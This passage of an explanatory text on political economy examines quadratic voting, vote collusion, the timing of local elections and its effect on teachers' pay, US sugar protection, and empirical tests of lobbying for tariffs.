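In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez tested storable and quadratic votes on real political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects.

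Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the four propositions by importance. One group then received a bonus vote. The other used a simplified quadratic system and could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2. After the researchers removed unusable responses, the groups had 306 and 313 members.

Neither system changed the result on any proposition. But each group provided only one election, so the researchers drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group's responses, using several assumptions about how people would vote. The table shows the averages. On the table's welfare scale, 0% is the expected result of a coin toss, and 100% means every proposition went to the side with more points.

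| | Bonus vote | Simplified quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new system | 85% | 98% |

Both systems produced higher welfare than majority rule on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Majority rule had already done very well in the quadratic group, which left little room for improvement.

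Some minority victories also reduced welfare. In simulations using people's actual votes, this happened in 28% of the simulations with a minority victory under the bonus vote and 36% under quadratic voting. The bonus vote did badly on the immigration proposition, where supporters assigned more points in total but opponents used more of their bonus votes. Under quadratic voting, 40% of participants cast the single heaviest vote, although the points they had assigned implied that only 24% should.

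These figures measure how well each system reflected people's priorities among four propositions, not how much each person had at stake. Everyone had 100 points to assign, so a person who would hardly notice any of the four results counted as much as one whose job depended on them. Participants also had no union or trade association to tell them how to use their votes.

### When voters coordinate

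Organised groups are a serious problem for quadratic voting because the price works as intended only when people act separately. In the earlier example, a farmer with $50 at stake stops at five votes because a sixth would cost another 11 cents and be worth only 10 cents to that farmer. But the sixth vote would also be worth 10 cents to each of the other 99 farmers. If an association persuades every farmer to buy just over nine votes, each pays about 81 cents instead of 25, and together they outvote the drinkers.

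The drinkers could win again if each bought a second vote. But that vote would cost a drinker 3 cents and bring him only 2 cents of benefit, so each would rather leave it to the others. In this example, quadratic voting therefore passes the total-stakes test when both groups free ride, but lets the farmers dominate when only the drinkers free ride.

A secret ballot makes the farmers' agreement harder to enforce, since each farmer could save 56 cents by going back to five votes without anyone knowing.

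People can also swap votes to get around the rising price of extra votes. Casella and Macé consider two voters who agree on two questions but care most about different ones. If each spends four credits on their own favourite, each question gets two votes. If each instead spends one credit on each question, each question still gets two votes for half the credits. If they spend all eight credits this way, each question gets about 2.8 votes.

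This gain grows with the number of people involved. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) describes voters who agree to spread their votes over one another's proposals. Suppose three voters each have one proposal and three credits. A voter who puts all three credits on their own proposal gives it √3 votes, or about 1.7. If all three voters instead put one credit on each proposal, every proposal gets three votes.

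Such deals rely on trust. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines how delegates vote on which projects to fund, where two colluding delegates can also gain a factor of √2. Delegates who expect to vote together again have a reason to keep their promises, so frequently changing the delegates makes collusion less likely. This would do little against farmers who belong to the same association for decades.

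Where nobody checks identities, a person doesn't need partners. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that make decisions on a blockchain, where people vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. Under a quadratic rule, an account with w tokens has √w votes. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes from one account, but 1,000 by splitting the tokens evenly among 100 accounts.

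Charging a fee for each account doesn't solve this. Suppose each account costs c tokens to set up and use. A person with a tokens who puts w in each account can afford a/(w + c) accounts and gets

a · √w / (w + c) votes.

The number of votes is highest when w equals c, at a/(2√c). Doubling the tokens then doubles the votes, as in a plain vote market. If the fee is one token, the person with 10,000 tokens can get 5,000 votes instead of 100.

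Bennett and colleagues applied this calculation to the ten most recent completed proposals at each of five such organisations. Under quadratic voting, splitting tokens in the best way would have multiplied an attacker's votes by between 1,172 and 4,039. At one of the organisations, Uniswap, about $75,000 could have won a $300 million vote. These results come from simulating the rule on past votes, not from actual attacks, but they show that quadratic voting needs a reliable way to limit each person to one account.

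An ordinary voter roll does that, but it can't stop people from selling their votes. A forum thread, *quadratic voting and collusion*, quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, warning that the system collapses into one dollar, one vote if people can sell their votes. Ballots would therefore have to be so private that voters couldn't prove how they had voted. That would deter buyers who demand proof, but farmers who trust their association and one another might cooperate without proof.

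## Do organised groups gain when fewer people vote?

Associations with loyal members can also gain from when an ordinary election is held. Off-cycle local elections are held on a different day from national or state elections, and on-cycle local elections are held on the same day. The political scientist Zoltan Hajnal estimates in UC San Diego's *How to Double Voter Turnout and Increase Representation During Local Elections* that about 70% of American city elections are off-cycle. Researchers can study who gains from low turnout by comparing places that elect the same kind of official on different days.

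In the costly voting model, raising the burden of voting by the same proportion for everyone favours neither side. Holding a school board election on a separate date has a different effect, because people must make a trip just to vote in it. Those with a lot at stake still come, but many of the others stay at home. When the election is held alongside a presidential one, people who have come to vote for president can vote for the school board with almost no extra effort. They do so whether or not they care much about it, and the result is close to a head count.

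Suppose a school district has 100,000 voters, and 2,000 of them work for its schools. If 80% of the employees vote whatever the date, they cast 1,600 votes. If 40% of everyone else votes in an on-cycle election, the employees make up about 4% of those voting. If only 10% of everyone else votes in an off-cycle election, the employees' share rises to 14%. They are still a minority, but they can decide a close race.

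Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, adds that low turnout makes campaigning more effective. Suppose a union brings out 500 supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. Its candidate then needs just over 47.5% of the other votes to win if 10,000 other people vote, but almost 49.4% if 40,000 do. If the candidate's share of those other votes is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%, the 500 supporters change the result about one time in eight with 10,000 other voters and one time in 32 with 40,000.

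The union may also find it easier to contact every likely voter when there are fewer of them and no presidential campaign competes for their attention. But people who vote in a school board election held on its own may already have firm opinions, so they may be harder to persuade. When two groups want opposite things, Anzia expects an off-cycle date to help whichever is larger and better organised.

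### Higher pay in off-cycle districts

School boards suit this test because teachers' unions are usually the strongest group in their elections, and everywhere they want higher pay. Teachers also help choose the people they will negotiate pay with. In Education Next's *The Union Label on the Ballot Box*, Terry Moe points out that business, ethnic and religious groups spread their resources over many public issues, while teachers' unions concentrate on education. He adds that the unions don't always win.

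Most states set one date for all their school board elections, and states differ in many other ways that affect pay. Anzia therefore used eight states where the date varied by district, and compared districts only with others in the same state. Of the 672 districts in her sample, 161 held off-cycle elections. She used salary schedules from 2003–04 to compare pay for teachers with the same qualifications.

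New teachers with a bachelor's degree earned 1.5% more in off-cycle districts. Teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience earned 3.8% more, or about $1,400 a year in Tennessee and $2,100 in California. The difference was 4.2% at the top of the pay scale. This pattern fits the view that unions work hardest for their senior members.

Off-cycle districts also tend to be larger and richer, and such districts pay more anyway. Anzia's figures adjust for enrolment, family income, ethnic composition and several other differences. Without these adjustments, the gaps would have been about 50% larger. A strong union might win both an off-cycle date and higher pay, in which case changing the date would affect pay less than the comparison suggests. The gaps barely changed when Anzia also adjusted for union membership, but she calls her measure of union strength crude.

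She looked at turnout directly in 238 districts in Minnesota. Average teacher pay was 2% higher where elections were off-cycle. A fall in turnout from 10% to 5% of registered voters was associated with 0.7% higher pay, and a fall from 30% to 25% with 0.3% higher pay. At 45% turnout, the relationship disappeared. This roughly matches the arithmetic of the 500 votes, since a fixed number of supporters makes up a smaller share of a larger electorate.

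Teachers may earn more in off-cycle districts because the people who vote there want to spend more on schools. To test this, Anzia looked at the pay of superintendents, who run the districts and usually don't belong to the union. Their pay was no higher in off-cycle districts, but the estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so it can't rule out a 2% difference like the one for teachers.

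### Did the date cause the difference?

Comparing a district before and after it changes its election date is more informative than comparing two districts that have always had different dates. Berry and Gersen (2011), in *Election Timing and Public Policy*, used a 1986 California law that let school boards move their elections from odd-numbered to even-numbered years. About two thirds had moved by 2008. Turnout averaged 13% of adults in odd years and 33% in even years.

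They compared salaries, in 2008 dollars, for a typical experienced teacher in 1987, when every district still voted in odd years, with average salaries from 1999 to 2008.

| | 1987 | 1999–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Districts that moved to even years | $60,517 | $60,845 |
| Districts that stayed in odd years | $62,516 | $63,433 |
| Gap | $1,999 | $2,588 |

Later salaries were about 4% higher in districts with odd-year elections, but more than three quarters of that gap existed before any district had changed its election date. The date can explain at most the $589 by which the gap grew, which is just under 1% of salary.

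This weakens Anzia's result too, because 80 of her 161 off-cycle districts were in California. When Berry and Gersen allowed for differences between districts, as she did, their 4% gap fell to about 2%. It fell to 1% when they also included each district's 1987 salary, and under some of their other methods even that gap could have been due to chance.

Districts that chose to move may also have been the ones trying to save money. Berry and Gersen tried to remove this influence by using the number of elected offices each county had in 1987. Counties with crowded ballots were less likely to let school boards join the ballot, for reasons that probably had little to do with teachers' pay. This method gave an effect of zero, which Berry and Gersen consider their most persuasive result. But the estimate is consistent with anything from 3% lower pay to 3% higher, so it is only weak evidence against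 an effect of 1%.

Texas provides a cleaner test because a 2006 law forced about a fifth of districts there to move their elections to the same day as national ones. Anzia (2012), in *The Election Timing Effect*, compared these districts with similar ones that didn't move and with themselves before the change. The districts that had to move gave teachers significantly lower raises afterwards. Berry and Gersen, citing an earlier version of the study, put the effect at about one percentage point, close to the 1% in California.

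An effect of about 1% is therefore more believable than one of 4%. The effect is small compared with the change in turnout. In California, turnout rose by about 150% and pay fell by about $600 relative to other districts. Berry and Gersen suggest several reasons why a union might not gain more from a low-turnout election. People who vote from a sense of duty may resemble everyone else, families can move to another district, and a board that gives the union too much may anger residents enough to vote. They also note that unions might gain in ways that don't appear in salaries, such as easier tenure or better working conditions.

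### Who comes to a low-turnout election?

If teachers gain through their own votes, they should be a much larger share of voters when few other people vote. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, tested this using more than 10,000 school tax and bond referendums in California, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin. They matched records of who voted with state licences for teachers, administrators and some support staff, then compared elections on different dates within the same district.

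The table compares presidential elections with special elections, which a district holds on a day without regular statewide contests.

| State | School employees' share of voters, presidential and special | Share aged 65 or over, presidential and special | Change in a measure's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2.0% and 2.3% | 37% and 52% | −16 points |
| Ohio | 5.5% and 9.2% | 35% and 43% | −10 points |
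| Texas | 6.8% and 7.7% | 39% and 55% | +15 points |
| Wisconsin | 9.7% and 11.8% | 36% and 44% | −18 points |

School employees make up a slightly larger share of voters in special elections, though most of the increases in Texas and Wisconsin are too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Even in Ohio, where the increase was largest, they were less than a tenth of voters. If all of them backed a measure, it would need about 45% of everyone else's votes to pass in a special election, compared with 47% in a presidential one. The average margin of victory or defeat was at least 8 percentage points in every state, so a bloc of this size would seldom change the result.

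The California figures also cast doubt on the idea that people with high stakes always vote. Overall turnout in special elections was less than half its presidential level, yet school employees' share of voters hardly rose. This implies that about half of the employees who voted for president stayed at home too. In Ohio, about 70% of such employees still voted, compared with about 42% of all presidential voters.

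These records include anyone who ever held a licence, even retired teachers and people who changed careers, so they overstate the bloc's size. But they also include employees who live in one district and work in another, who have less reason to vote where they live. Moe found that school employees in Southern California voted at much higher rates in the district that employed them. In one 1997 school board election there, 108 district employees voted and the margin was 89 votes. However, they were only about 6% of voters, and Moe chose the case to show what was possible rather than typical.

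Anzia quotes a Michigan school board member who described a much larger bloc. The member said teachers can supply 1,600 of the votes if 3,000 people vote in June, but are a minor factor when 16,000 people vote in November. Those 1,600 votes would be 53% of the total in June and 10% in November. The four states' averages are far below 53%, but the 1,600 may have included many friends, relatives and parents whom the teachers persuaded to vote. Kogan and colleagues couldn't identify such allies, so their results put an upper limit on how much teachers gain from their own votes, but not on how much they gain by mobilising other people.

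The largest change was in the age of voters. Older people seldom have children at school, and many live on fixed incomes, so one would expect them to oppose higher school taxes. In three of the states, measures were less likely to pass in special elections. The exception was Texas, which is also the state that freezes a homeowner's school property tax at age 65. Older homeowners there can therefore support a new school without paying for it. Districts choose when to hold their referendums, so the date may not have caused these differences. But a powerful bloc of teachers would not explain why measures did better in special elections in one state and worse in three.

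Kogan and colleagues suggest that older voters might explain the difference in teachers' pay as well. People without children at school may watch the board less closely, which would make it easier for a union to influence board members. They may also rely more on the union's endorsement when they know little about the candidates. Either way, the union would gain from low turnout without supplying many of the votes. Nobody has yet tested these explanations directly.

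### Why cities and counties look different

If low turnout strengthened organised groups everywhere, moving elections on-cycle should also change what cities and counties do. *The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing* (de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw, 2026) covers elections in 661 cities and 578 counties between 1990 and 2022. Turnout in mayoral elections averaged 13.8% of the population off-cycle and 29.1% on-cycle. Within the same city, moving elections on-cycle more than doubled turnout.

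They then followed spending and staffing in places that moved on-cycle. The table gives the estimated change, with its range of uncertainty in brackets.

| | Cities | Counties |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per resident | −3.5% (−8% to +1%) | −1.6% (−5.9% to +2.6%) |
| Average pay of employees | +0.6% (−1% to +2%) | +0.7% (−1% to +3%) |
| Employees per resident | −3.5% (−7% to 0%) | −0.1% (−4% to +4%) |

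De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw conclude that the election date has no substantial effect on these policies. Their results rule out a large change in average pay, but the figures for cities are consistent with a fall of 1%, the size of the effect in the better school studies. The number of employees probably fell, if it changed at all, and a union may care as much about jobs as about pay.

Average pay may also hide gains by the best-organised workers. If police officers and firefighters account for a third of a city's payroll and an off-cycle election date raises only their pay, by 3%, average pay rises by just 1%. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw did not examine police and fire salaries separately, and they point out that organised groups would be most likely to gain there. They cite Anzia's later finding that off-cycle cities in California spend more on salaries and retirement benefits.

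A city council also makes decisions on housing, roads, policing and parks, and each attracts different groups. If a developers' association wants lower taxes and firefighters want higher pay, an off-cycle election can't help both get their way on the budget. In most school districts, the teachers' union's main rivals are business groups, which take part less often, while parents' associations and other school employees are usually its allies. This could plausibly explain the difference between school boards and cities, but Anzia had no measure of rival groups' strength to test it.

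A union may also have influence that doesn't depend on turnout. If it bargains skilfully or lobbies the mayor, it may get the same raise whenever the election is held, and comparing election dates would then show no effect, however powerful the union was. So the results for cities are evidence against the idea that organised groups get much of their power from low turnout, but they don't show that such groups are weak.

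Homeowners also have a lot at stake in local elections, because new housing nearby may affect what is often their largest asset. They can recognise this without an organisation. Ornstein (2019), in *Election Timing and the Politics of Urban Growth*, found that homeowners made up a larger share of voters in off-cycle city elections than in presidential ones. In California, referendums permitting new housing failed more often off-cycle, and off-cycle cities issued fewer building permits. But de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw found no increase in permits for apartment buildings when cities moved on-cycle, and they cite later work by Ornstein on California that also found little effect on policy.

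### When the public wants something else

An average across all cities could miss an effect that appears only where an organised group and the public disagree. If a city's residents are happy to spend more on public employees, holding elections off-cycle would make little difference. In *Off-Cycle and Off Center*, Dynes, Hartney and Hayes (2021) studied 1,600 large American cities and found that policy followed residents' views less closely in cities with off-cycle elections, but only on issues where an organised group wanted something different from the median resident. Conservative cities with off-cycle elections spent more on city workers than their residents wanted.

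*Who Governs, Voters or Organized Interests*, Steelman's summary of the research, reports that off-cycle cities spend about twice as much per resident on city employees as voters in the most conservative cities would typically prefer. That gap seems too large for the election date alone to explain, since studies that follow places over time find changes of a few per cent at most. Dynes and colleagues compared different cities, and conservative cities with off-cycle elections may differ from those without them in other ways that affect spending. Still, a moderate effect in conservative cities could disappear in an average that includes many liberal ones.

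School boards show a similar pattern. Hartney and Hayes (2021), in *Off-Cycle and Out of Sync*, compared districts within the same state and found that board members were more likely to share their constituents' political views when elected on-cycle. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw also found a modest effect in cities and counties, where moving on-cycle brought the Democratic share of the local vote about 3.7 percentage points closer to its share in presidential elections.

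Hajnal, Hartney and colleagues, in *Election Dates and Voter Knowledge*, found that on-cycle voters knew about as much as off-cycle voters in three surveys, which asked about city government, suburban politics and schools. The results give little support to the idea that the extra voters in on-cycle elections are unusually ignorant. Supporters of off-cycle elections have argued for a century that voters who make a special trip pay closer attention to local affairs, which would be an advantage of low turnout. The surveys compared different people in different places, so they can't show how knowledge changes when a place moves its elections. Arizona, California, Nevada, New York, Virginia and West Virginia have all passed laws in the past decade that require at least some local elections to share a date with state or federal ones.

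### Can pay show who should have won?

None of these comparisons shows whether teachers' extra pay passes the total-stakes test. Suppose holding elections off-cycle raises pay by $2,000 a year for each of 300 teachers in a district of 30,000 residents, and taxes cover the cost. Each resident loses $20 a year, so each teacher has 100 times as much at stake, but the teachers' total gain and the residents' total loss are both $600,000 a year.

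Whether the raise counts as domination then depends on its effects beyond the transfer of money. If the tax wastes another 10 cents for every dollar it raises, the residents lose $660,000 and the raise is domination. If higher pay also keeps good teachers in the district, and each resident values that at $3, the residents' net loss falls to $570,000 and the teachers deserve to win. A small error in either estimate would change the answer.

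Berry and Gersen looked for such a benefit in California's test scores. Schools in on-cycle districts scored slightly higher than similar schools in off-cycle districts, which would suggest that off-cycle districts gained nothing from the extra pay. But in the 12 districts that changed their election date while the test was in use, scores moved slightly in the opposite direction, and that estimate was far too uncertain to mean much. California largely sets each district's budget, so higher salaries leave less money for things such as books or additional staff, and students may lose more than taxpayers do.

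The on-cycle salary isn't a neutral standard either, because an election that is close to a head count can leave a small group with less than it deserves. The median resident, the standard Dynes and colleagues use, has the same limitation. If teachers' pay falls after a district moves on-cycle, that is evidence that they had gained from low turnout. The gain may have been undeserved, or it may have reflected the weight that their larger stakes deserved.

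## Does trade protection show small producers beating consumers?

The stakes in trade policy are easier to estimate than those in teachers' pay, because economists can compare a good's domestic price with its price abroad. Tariffs, which tax imports, and quotas, which limit their quantity, let domestic producers charge more than the world price, so a few producers gain a great deal and every buyer loses a little.

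### American sugar

The US government keeps the price of sugar high in three ways. It lends money to sugar processors, who can hand over their sugar instead of repaying if the price falls too low. It limits how much sugar they may sell, and it puts a high tariff on imports above a fixed quantity. In 2022, refined beet sugar sold for 52.3 cents a pound wholesale in the United States and 24.2 cents on the world market.

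The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected estimates of who gains and who loses. The table shows the yearly figures from GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023).

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to sugar producers | $1.4 to $2.7 billion | $100,000 to $190,000 per farm |
| Loss to all sugar users, including food manufacturers | $2.5 to $3.5 billion | |
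| Part of that loss borne by final consumers | $1.0 to $3.4 billion | $3 to $10 per person |
| Net loss to the US economy | $780 million to $1.6 billion | about $2 to $5 per person |

By these estimates, the sugar programme is a case of domination. About 14,000 farms gain less in total than everyone else loses, and the average farm has at least 10,000 times as much at stake as the average consumer. The largest 1% of farms, about 140, plant a quarter of the acreage. If gains are proportional to acreage, each of them receives between $2.5 million and $4.8 million a year.

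Some of the underlying studies are more than twenty years old, and the gap between American and world prices has widened since then. Counting stakes in dollars probably also makes the programme look better than it is, because poor households spend nearly four times as large a share of their budgets on sugar as rich households do, and a dollar matters more to them.

The American Sugar Alliance, which represents sugar growers, disputes this account. It credits the industry with more than 151,000 jobs and argues that food companies would keep the savings from cheaper sugar. But most of those jobs might exist without the programme. GAO cites one estimate that the programme raises employment on sugar farms by 4%, or about 1,300 of the 34,000 people those farms hired in 2017, and another that it eliminates about 18,500 jobs in food manufacturing.

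If food companies would keep the savings, the total loss is no smaller, but much of it falls on large firms with good reason to fight back. They do so through their own campaign group, the Alliance for Fair Sugar Policy, whose head is quoted in Snack Food & Wholesale Bakery's *US Government Accountability Office report demands reforms to US sugar program*. So free riding among consumers can't fully explain the growers' success.

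Growers may win because sugar is their livelihood, while even makers of sweets and chocolate spend only about a tenth of their materials budget on it. Farmers also grow sugar in at least 14 states, which gives them 28 senators to lobby. Few voters see what the programme costs them. Congress requires the government to run it at no cost to the federal budget as far as possible, so buyers pay for it through higher prices. Congress also renews it as part of a much larger farm bill.

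Foreign producers who are allowed to sell sugar in the United States also gain, because they get the high American price. In an earlier report, also titled *Sugar Program*, GAO put the net loss for 1998 at about $900 million. About $500 million of this was waste, and the rest went to foreign producers. The programme therefore fails the total-stakes test even if foreigners' gains count as much as Americans' losses.

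### How industries bid for protection

Sugar is an extreme case. US trade barriers raise the price of imported refined sugar by more than half, and that of butter, the next most protected good, by about 21%. A theory of protection has to explain why some industries get so much more of it than others.

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Protection For Sale*, which Grossman and Helpman released as a working paper in 1992 and published as an article in 1994. In this model, politicians already in office sell tariffs directly, whereas Grossman and Helpman's other model dealt with campaign money spent on uninformed voters.

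Some industries have a lobby and others don't. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute for every possible set of tariffs, taking the other lobbies' offers into account. The government then chooses the tariffs that maximise

a · W + C,

where W is the real income of all citizens together, C is the total of the contributions and a is the weight on public welfare. If a is 5, the government will harm the public by $1 only for a contribution of more than $5.

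Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, show that ordinary bargaining leads to the same tariffs. The government and the lobbies choose the policy that maximizes their joint gain, and contributions divide that gain among them. In effect, the government gives a weight of *a* to each dollar that an ordinary citizen gains and *a* + 1 to each dollar that a lobby member gains. This is the total-stakes test with extra weight on lobby members, and the smaller *a* is, the more it favors them.

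Suppose a tariff raises the price of a good by one cent. Domestic producers gain one cent on every unit they sell, and buyers pay it. If the industry has a lobby, lobby members receive all of this money as producers but also pay a share α of it as buyers, where α is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby. Their net gain is 1 − α of the transfer. If the industry has no lobby, members of other lobbies receive none of the transfer and still pay α of it.

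The higher price also causes waste, because people give up imports that they valued at more than the world price. The waste is larger when imports respond strongly to the price, and it carries a weight of a + α, since lobby members bear part of it too. The government raises the tariff until a further increase would do as much harm by this reckoning as good. That gives

t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] · (z / e).

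| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The tariff, as a share of the world price |
| I | 1 if the industry has a lobby, 0 if it doesn't |
| α | The share of the population that belongs to a lobby |
| a | The weight on public welfare, compared with contributions |
| z | Domestic output divided by imports |
| e | The percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1% |

An organised industry gets a higher tariff when it is large compared with imports, because each cent the tariff adds to the price then brings it more money. The tariff is lower when buyers readily give up imports as prices rise, because it then causes more waste. Becker made a similar prediction about wasteful transfers in general.

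An industry without a lobby gets a negative tariff, meaning a subsidy on competing imports, because members of other lobbies want to buy its products cheaply. If every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the lobbies' demands cancel out and the result is free trade.

The table shows how much depends on a, assuming that one-tenth of the population belongs to a lobby and that z and e are equal.

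| Weight on public welfare (a) | Extra weight on a lobby member's dollar | Tariff for an organised industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 450% |
| 3 | 33% | 41% |
| 5 | 20% | 21% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

### A government that hardly notices contributions

Goldberg and Maggi tested the formula on 1983 data from 107 American manufacturing Industries. They used barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and anti-dumping duties, because countries negotiate their tariffs with one another and the theory is about a government that acts alone. They measured protection as the share of an industry's imports that faced any such barrier. Every industry had made some campaign contributions, so they counted an industry as organised if it had given more than a set amount.

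The results broadly matched the theory. Among industries without a lobby, those facing more imports had more protection, and organised industries differed significantly from this pattern. However, the prediction most relevant to special-interest power is that protection rises with z among organised industries, and Goldberg and Maggi found only weak evidence for it.

Goldberg and Maggi estimated a at about 70, having put it between 50 and 88 in the working-paper version (1997). Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also tested the theory's predictions about how much industries spend on lobbying. They too found that American policy fitted the theory only if the government gave contributions very little weight.

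Goldberg and Maggi explain the high figure by the low level of protection. On average, only 13% of an industry's imports faced a barrier. If contributions mattered much, the formula would imply far more protection. Goldberg and Maggi could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about public welfare.

With the weight *a* at 70, a dollar gained by a lobby member counts only 1.4% more than a dollar gained by anyone else, so almost no policy that fails the total-stakes test could survive. For example, even if sugar growers gain $2.7 billion and the net loss is only $780 million, the government would prefer to abolish the sugar programme unless *a* were below about 3.5. A few industries can therefore have far more influence than the rest even when the average weight is high.

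Goldberg and Maggi also estimate that lobbies represent about 88% of the population (the parameter α). This estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, most of the people who pay for protection have a lobby of their own, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a small minority beating the public.

### Why the estimates might be wrong

Part of the trouble may be the way researchers measured protection. In 1983, only 7% of car imports counted as facing a barrier, although limits on Japanese cars had about the same effect as a 60% tariff. But when Goldberg and Maggi assumed protection was three times what they had measured, the estimate of *a* fell only to about 52.

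The government collects the money from a tariff, but foreign sellers or importers may keep the gains from a quota, as they do with sugar. *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing* (Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann, 2005) changes the theory to allow for this. A government that gets none of the money has less reason to restrict imports, so it may grant little protection even if it cares a lot about contributions.

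Lobbies can also cancel each other out. Suppose sugar growers offer $2 million for a higher tariff and sweet makers offer $2 million for a lower one. The tariff doesn't change, and a researcher who looks only at the growers concludes that their $2 million had no effect. Valdez (2022), in *The Distributional Effects of Lobbying*, models a contest between large and small firms over regulation in which both sides pay and the policy doesn't change. He argues that tests that ignore opposing lobbies will make governments look more concerned with public welfare than they are. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, in *Lobbying competition over trade policy*, apply the same idea to tariffs.

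Estimates for India are much lower. Cadot, Grether and Olarreaga, in *India's Trade Policy for Sale*, allow for lobbying by firms that use imported materials and estimate that a is 5. In a later version, Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga put it at 3. Both papers use trade and production figures, not data on contributions, to infer which industries are organised. Contributions may sway India's government more easily, so the difference doesn't prove that the American estimates are wrong.

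An industry can also offer politicians more than contributions, such as votes. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, describe a farm bill with $22 billion of subsidies, passed in an election cycle when agricultural groups contributed less than $3.7 million, or about $6,000 of subsidy for every dollar given. But about 4 million voters had jobs connected with farming, and their earlier work implies that a politician would have had to spend up to $400 on campaigning to win each of those votes some other way. If the votes are valued at $400 each and added to the contributions, the return falls to less than $14 per dollar.

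This explanation changes how to interpret a large value of *a*. An industry that can deliver votes may get its tariff without paying much for it, so organisation can have a strong effect even when money has a weak one. Bombardini and Trebbi report that an industry's contributions are highest in congressional districts where it has about 18,000 employees. It gives less in districts where it employs more people than that, presumably because the representative already has reason to listen.

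Some economists doubt that the tests support the theory. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) ask whether the usual method could produce the same results even if tariffs weren't for sale. They later devised a test that doesn't require classifying industries as organised or unorganised. If the theory is right, the most heavily protected industries should mostly be organised ones, so protection should rise with z among them. They applied the test to Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data in *A Quantile-based Test of Protection for Sale Model* (2010) and found no evidence of this pattern.

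### Working backwards from tariffs

A newer approach assumes only that politicians choosing tariffs don't pass up changes that would help some citizens and hurt none. Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, estimated how imports of thousands of products affect the earnings of workers in each industry and state. They then looked at which products had high tariffs in 2017. If those tariffs mostly protect metalworkers, the government is acting as if it values a dollar earned by a metalworker more than a dollar earned by someone else.

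This kind of favouritism accounted for about a third of the differences among American tariffs, nearly all of it between industries rather than states. The implied value of an extra dollar for workers in clothing, vehicles and metals was 138% higher than average. That is far more than the 1.4% from the older tests, but it covers only three industries and includes every reason for favouring them.

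The gains from favouritism in tariffs were concentrated. When people are ranked by how much they gained, those at the 99th percentile earned $2,814 more and those at the 90th earned $529 more. Those at the 10th percentile lost $624, many times what sugar protection costs the average consumer. Small losses on many goods can add up to an amount that people would notice if it came as a single bill.

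Lobbying seems to be part of the reason. Whether an industry lobbied explained about a fifth of the differences in how much the government appeared to value people's income, while living in a swing state made little difference. BFI's *Why is Trade Not Free?* (2023), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that the industries that lobbied most gained almost $5,000 per worker a year and spent less than $100 per worker on lobbying.

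That leaves four fifths unexplained. The method also doesn't show whether politicians favour steelworkers because steel companies lobby or because the public sympathises with them. If the reason is public sympathy, politicians could favour steelworkers without a special interest having beaten the majority.

### When voters want protection

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that protection is popular. He compared economists' and the public's answers to a 1996 survey and found that the public was much more likely to blame the country's economic problems on companies sending jobs abroad. The gap remained after he adjusted for income and job security, so he attributed it to people's beliefs about the economy rather than what they stood to lose.

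Caplan agrees with the theory of rational ignorance that one vote almost never changes a result, but he draws a different conclusion. Someone who enjoys believing that foreigners are taking advantage of the country can vote on that belief with almost no personal consequences, because the tariff will pass or fail regardless. People therefore have little reason to give up an appealing mistake. Because these mistakes tend to favour protection, they don't cancel out in a large electorate.

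When the International Social Survey Programme asked people in the 1990s whether their country should limit imports to protect its economy, more agreed than disagreed in many countries, including the United States. But answers depend heavily on the question. In early 2025, about four in five Americans told Gallup that they saw foreign trade mainly as an opportunity for growth, not a threat.

If consumers support a tariff that costs them money, it isn't clear which side to count their stakes on. Some may be willing to pay to keep American farms, and the sugar programme would pass the total-stakes test if the average person valued keeping them at more than about $5 a year. Others may support the tariff because they wrongly think it makes them richer. They lose money from a policy they voted for, which is a failure of democracy but not a case of a minority beating the majority.

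Public opinion, however, poorly explains why some industries get more protection than others. Hardly anyone who favours protection in general has a view on whether sugar should get more of it than butter. If tariffs followed public opinion, American tariffs would also have been higher than they were for many years. In 2016, the average was only 2.0%.

Trade agreements may have kept protection low. Adão, Becko and colleagues (2026), in *A World Trading System For Whom?*, infer from tariffs around the world that countries value a dollar for foreigners only 25% less than a dollar for their own residents. They take this as a sign that world trade rules make governments consider much of the harm their tariffs do abroad. If so, low tariffs are weak evidence that a government puts its own public ahead of its lobbies.

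### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the United States raised tariffs on most of its major trading partners. Pujolas and Rossbach (2026), in *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism*, calculate that the average tariff had reached 19.5% by January 1, 2026, nearly ten times its 2016 level. They estimate that the new tariffs bring the government an extra $364 billion a year but leave Americans $110 billion worse off, even after counting that revenue as a gain. The loss is about $320 per person, compared with $2 to $5 from the sugar programme.

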